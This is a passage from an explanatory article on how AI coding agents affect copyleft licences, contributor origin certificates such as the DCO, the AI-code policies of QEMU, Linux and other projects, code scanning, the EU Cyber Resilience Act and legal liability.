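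*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues against such rewriting. Copyleft worked because rewriting the Linux kernel or the GNU compilers would have taken skilled engineers years, so companies accepted the licence terms instead. If an agent can produce an equivalent program on demand, a company can benefit from a shared project and give nothing back. The paper calls AI a "copyleft-laundering machine" and treats chardet as the first prominent example.

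Both sides describe the same drop in the time a rewrite takes. Mandel and colleagues argue that the law tolerated reverse engineering partly because it was slow, which gave the original developer a head start. Wine, a free program that runs Windows software on other systems, took 15 years to reach version 1.0. Blanchard needed five days to rewrite chardet, although it is a far smaller program. The same legal rule allows both, and it would be hard to forbid Blanchard's rewrite without also forbidding Wine.

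Meeker doubts that many companies will rewrite libraries to avoid their licences. A company that does so has to maintain its own version indefinitely, which usually costs more than complying, and others may not trust that version. This argument was strong when people did the maintenance, but it weakens as agents take over more of that work. It never applied to Blanchard, whose users received the new version automatically.

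Proprietary software faces the same threat, as the Adobe replacements show. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* claims that such projects make copyright in commercial software irrelevant, which is premature because reviewers found PhotoCraft barely usable and its interface may infringe. According to the site, users complained in late October that Claude Opus 5.5 had begun to refuse reverse-engineering tasks. Such refusals would do little to protect copyleft projects, because a request to redesign a program whose source is public looks like ordinary work.

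Mandel and colleagues describe four options for the law and recommend none of them. The law could stay as it is, restrict AI-assisted reverse engineering, free it from existing limits, or allow it only for people who own the device or program they are studying. The last option would not help copyleft authors, because they give everyone a copy.

Some projects are acting before the law is settled. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on Apple's recent computers, moved its code from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding that someone had used AI to get around its licence, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). A rewrite that keeps some of the code's protected expression would now need to come with source code under the GPL, whereas the MIT licence required only a notice. The GPL still can't stop anyone from studying Asahi's code and writing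 their own.

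## How projects and companies make contributors vouch for origin

Maintainers can't watch an outsider write a patch, so many projects ask each contributor to state in writing that they have the right to submit it. Companies ask their suppliers for similar promises and back them up with scans and records. Both practices began when people wrote the code and could usually remember where it came from.

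### The Developer Certificate of Origin

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. Linux had no systematic record of who had vouched for which lines, and its developers introduced one the next year. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, or DCO, is a short statement that many other projects have since adopted. A contributor accepts it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with his name and email address to each change. He must certify one of the first three clauses, and the fourth applies in every case:

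- (a) He created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence named in the file.
- (b) The contribution is based on earlier work that, to the best of his knowledge, is under a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives him the right to submit his version.
- (c) Someone else who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave him the contribution directly, and he has not changed it.
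- (d) He understands that the contribution and his sign-off will stay on public record indefinitely.

Suppose the developer in the test case also offers his 60-line function to a project under the MIT licence. He could argue that he created part of it, but he has no right to submit the 18 protected lines under MIT. Clause (a) has no exception for ignorance, so his statement would be false even if he believed it.

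In clause (b), "to the best of my knowledge" applies only to whether the earlier work has a suitable licence. The contributor must also have the right under that licence to submit the code, and can't name the licence of a library they have never heard of. Clause (c) requires that another person has already certified the code, which a coding agent can't do because it isn't a person.

### Whether an agent's user can truthfully sign

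QEMU, whose software lets one computer imitate another, decided in 2025 that contributors could not vouch for the origin of AI-generated code. QEMU's *Code provenance* says a contributor "has to fully understand the copyright and license status" of what he submits. Models train on code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the legal status of their output is unsettled. QEMU therefore considered it unclear how anyone could meet clause (b) or (c) of the Developer Certificate of Origin with generated code. It refused any patch that it knew or suspected contained such code, though contributors could still use AI for research and debugging.

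Daniel Berrangé, who first drafted QEMU's ban, worried that he might be reading too much into the DCO. A colleague took over the proposal, *docs*, and kept his text largely because "Relaxing policy is easier than tightening it."

The usual reply is that human contributors could never be certain of their code's origin either. A programmer can reproduce something he has forgotten reading, as George Harrison did with a tune, or misread an employment contract that gives his employer everything he writes. Projects have accepted sign-offs from such people for 20 years. Bonzini took a similar view in *docs/code-provenance*, where he explained how QEMU could make exceptions to its ban. He wrote that an exception would adopt "a position that a reasonable contributor could have", though it would not solve the copyright problem.

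The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) can't demand certainty, but contributors who typed a function themselves usually have some basis for signing, because they would probably remember copying it from a website. An agent's users have no such memory. If they haven't looked at the session log or run a scan, they have almost no basis for signing. If they have done both and found nothing, their basis may be better than most programmers' memories. They could still be wrong about a function that the model memorised and restructured, but that would be an honest mistake of the kind that projects have always tolerated.

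### How QEMU relaxed its ban

In May, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the policy. He argued that the DCO concerns the legal right to contribute code, not creative expression, and that this question was still open. He thought the balance of risk had changed, because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble and companies such as Red Hat considered the risk acceptable. He conceded that individual developers lack a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

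His proposal allowed AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, where QEMU could easily undo any copyright violation. Contributors could use AI for core code that other parts depend on only if a maintainer agreed beforehand. They would label their use of AI with a line beginning "AI-used-for:". Because other projects use different wording, the label would also show whether a contributor had read the policy.

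QEMU adopted new rules in December, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). The rules allow AI code if it is labelled and the submitter takes responsibility for it, but the community has put off a decision on large changes. Only people may write to maintainers, although they may use AI to correct their grammar.

None of this explains how a contributor who could not comply with clause (b) before can do so now. The proposal's limits reduce the harm from false certificates, which is a sensible aim for a small project. The absence of legal trouble is weaker support for the change. It suggests that disputes are rare, but copied lines are hard to find and open-source authors seldom sue, so it gives no reason to think that the certificates are true.

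### Linux and the disclosure label

The Linux kernel never banned AI code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document allows only a human to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin and bars agents from adding the sign-off line. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it.

In 2026 the kernel project also began asking contributors to label AI-assisted patches "Assisted-by". The label at first named the model, but in July Brauner (2026) shortened this to "LLM" in *coding-assistants* because naming models gave free advertising to proprietary software companies.

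The label didn't work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in one release carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the label in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, saying he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI-written. If contributors lied, he wrote, "well, that's on them". He later supported dropping the label.

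On October 8 the kernel's maintainers agreed at a meeting in Prague to end the requirement. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) slightly overstates the change, because maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They prefer the contributor to explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The change to the written rules was still awaiting approval in mid-October.

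Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called bans on AI tools stupid and said he expects developers to understand what they are doing. That rule helps prevent bugs, but it doesn't help establish where code came from, because a developer can understand a function without knowing it was copied.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that without labels nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux people wrote, so the GPL will become unenforceable in the United States. Most of Linux is older than coding agents, and authors can describe their human contribution when they register a copyright, whether or not the patch had a label. But someone suing over a recent function might need to prove that a person wrote it, and in ten years a label attached to the change itself would be easier to find than a cover letter in an email archive.

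### Bans and foundation guidance

In April 2024 Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, said it would presume AI-generated code to be "tainted" and require written approval from its core team. Contributors therefore have to persuade the team that the code is clean.

Gentoo's ban on AI-generated contributions doesn't cover software it packages from other projects, including the Linux kernel. OSnews calls a no-AI policy "basically an empty gesture" for Linux distributions because the kernel contains AI-written code. That is true if the aim is an AI-free system, but a ban still keeps a distribution from vouching for AI-generated code in its own work.

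In 2026, some projects moved towards allowing AI-generated code and others towards banning it. Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban in November with a policy of reducing AI code and allowing exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). In *Add QEP428*, nyalldawson proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS. Related stories listed by OpenNET report that OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, banned AI-generated code and that NetworkManager, a Linux networking tool, allowed it.

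Foundations that host many projects generally allow AI code under certain conditions. The Linux Foundation's guidance, first published in 2023, asks contributors to check that the AI tool's terms don't conflict with the project's licence. If the output contains someone else's material, contributors need permission to use it and must pass on its notices. The OpenInfra Foundation allows AI contributions if both the contributor and the reviewer follow its checklists.

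The Apache Software Foundation's guidance deals most directly with contributors not knowing where code came from. A contributor needs reasonable certainty that the AI output contains no third-party material, or only material he may use. He can get it from a tool that reports similarities to its training data or from a code scan. This standard is easier to meet than QEMU's old one of full understanding, and the contributor can run these checks before he signs. Apache also recommends labelling AI-generated changes "Generated-by".

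### The ext4 driver for OpenBSD

In March 2026 a developer announced a driver that let OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, read and write ext4, the file system that most Linux computers use. He said ChatGPT and Claude Code wrote all of it. He reviewed the code, checked for errors, built the system and tested it. In his tests the driver moved data at 600 megabytes a second, compared with 830 for OpenBSD's own file system.

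OpenBSD needs each author's permission to combine their files with its own and redistribute them. The project objected that if no human wrote the files, nobody can give that permission under copyright law.

Critics replied that nobody needs permission to use material without copyright. They are right about American law if the driver is entirely new. In Britain, the developer might even own the copyright in computer-generated code and be able to license it himself. But neither argument applies if the model reproduced parts of Linux's own ext4 driver, which is under GPLv2. The developer could not rule that out with his tests, because they could only show that the driver worked.

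That would have been the better reason to refuse, though it is hard to investigate. The ext4 format determines how data is laid out on the disk, so any two ext4 drivers will resemble each other in many places, and a court would filter out those similarities. Somebody would have to compare the rest with Linux by hand. OpenBSD's volunteers had good reason to leave that work to the person who wanted the driver accepted.

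### Scans and agent logs in companies

Companies that ship software often scan it for known packages and copied fragments before release. An engineer or lawyer then has to decide which matches matter. If a scan of a million-line product flags 400 passages and each takes ten minutes to review, the job takes about 67 hours. It takes less work to scan an agent's code as it enters the project, when the developer can replace a suspicious function the same day.

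Black Duck, which sells code scanners, reported in 2026 that it had found licence conflicts in 68% of 947 audited codebases, up from 56% in its previous report. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, and many of its audits take place before acquisitions, so the sample is not typical of all software. The figures also do not isolate the effect of AI, since the rise could reflect more open-source packages in each product or a change in the mix of customers.

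A scan is more useful alongside the agent's session log. A company can use the log to automatically compare each new function with the files the agent opened while writing it. There might be 50 such files, rather than millions of public projects, so the company can use slower methods that recognise renamed or reorganised code. It should also keep the model's name, the filter settings and the scan results, because an indemnity claim against the vendor may depend on them.

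Many companies also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components that usually gives each one's version and often its licence. Tools build most of these lists from package managers' records, so they include installed libraries but omit code pasted into a source file. A company therefore can't rely on a list built this way to prove that a product contains no GPL code.

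### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union regulation adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence" when they build third-party components, including free open-source ones, into products with digital elements. The duty is meant to keep those components from compromising the product's security, not to establish where their code came from. A manufacturer might check whether a library still receives security updates and whether public databases list any weaknesses in it.

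Manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited weaknesses began in September 2026. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for.

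The Act does not require anyone to comply with a software licence. If the 48 lines in the test case are secure, the company can meet its duties under the Act while infringing the library's copyright. But a company that has identified a component for security reasons can look up its licence with little extra work.

### Warranties in supply contracts and acquisitions

Business customers often ask their software suppliers to warrant that the product infringes nobody's copyright. If the promise is unconditional, a supplier breaks it by shipping the 18 protected lines, even if it did not know they were protected. Suppliers therefore try to add "to the supplier's knowledge". Customers often respond by defining knowledge to include whatever certain managers would have learned from a reasonable inquiry, so it again matters whether anyone checked the log.

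Buyers of software companies ask for similar warranties, commonly including one that no product contains copyleft code in a way that would require the company to release its own source code. They may run their own scan of the code before the sale and ask which parts AI wrote.

Suppose the test-case company is sold for $20 million, and the buyer holds back $1 million for 18 months in case a warranty proves false. Eight months later, the buyer finds the 48 lines and spends $30,000 on replacing them and settling with the library's owner. Under an unconditional warranty, the buyer can normally deduct the $30,000 from the money it held back, subject to any minimum claim in the contract. If the warranty covered only what the sellers knew, the buyer would probably bear the cost. Not knowing where the code came from can therefore save the sellers money if the contract limits the warranty in this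 way, but it gives neither side a defence against the library's owner.

### When a false certificate is worse than silence

The developer in the test case is liable for the copy with or without a DCO sign-off, but the sign-off can affect the damages. If he had read a match report naming the GPLv2 library and signed anyway, the signature would be good evidence that he had considered his rights and disregarded the owner's. If he had no warning, the signature would add little evidence of disregard.

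Signing the certificate also creates a risk that saying nothing does not, because the project or a company that uses its code could sue the developer for misrepresentation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another summary that American judges often follow, a false statement can be fraudulent even if the speaker didn't know it was false, provided he knew he lacked the basis he implied for it. English law has treated a statement made without belief in its truth as fraud since *Derry v. Peek* (1889). A developer who signs clause (a) while thinking "I have no idea where this came from" is close to both descriptions.

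Anyone suing would still have to prove that they relied on the certificate and lost money as a result. A volunteer project rarely loses much, but a manufacturer that had to withdraw a product might. No court seems to have held a contributor liable for a false DCO sign-off, so the risk is probably small for someone who made ordinary checks.

A project that requires the DCO will reject an unsigned patch, so saying nothing is of little use. The contributor does better to disclose what he knows, which could be that an agent wrote the function, that he found no outside source in its log and that a scan found no match. The project can then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and it would struggle to argue later that he had misled it. Reymont disclosed his use of AI in the OCaml pull request, but he could not give a similar account of where the files came from.

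A certificate gives the project only limited protection. *Cosmopolitan* relied on an author's assurances and still had to pay damages in *De Acosta*, and the Hamburg court found Fantec negligent for trusting its supplier. In the United States, though, a sign-off from a contributor with a good record could help a project show that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

### Whether records expose a company or protect it

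Some companies may be tempted to keep no agent logs, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand them. A log showing that the agent opened the library's file and left out the header would prove copying and give the library's owner the start of a claim over the missing notice. Without a log, the owner would have to argue from the similarity of the two programs.

That would not be difficult in the test case, because the 48 lines match word for word. Deleting the log would take more evidence away from the company than from the owner. A log with no trace of the library would be the company's best evidence that it was an innocent infringer. A log can also help the company defend an independent rewrite, show which lines its own programmers wrote, or find every other product that contains the same function.

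Deleting records becomes much riskier once a company expects a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable or, in serious cases, decide the whole lawsuit against the company. Routine deletion before any dispute is usually lawful and may be justified, because logs can contain passwords and personal data.

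The company could reasonably remove such details and keep the rest for as long as it sells the product, plus at least the three years in which a copyright owner can sue. But it should check the logs as it goes, because a log can be used against the company years later even if nobody there read it.
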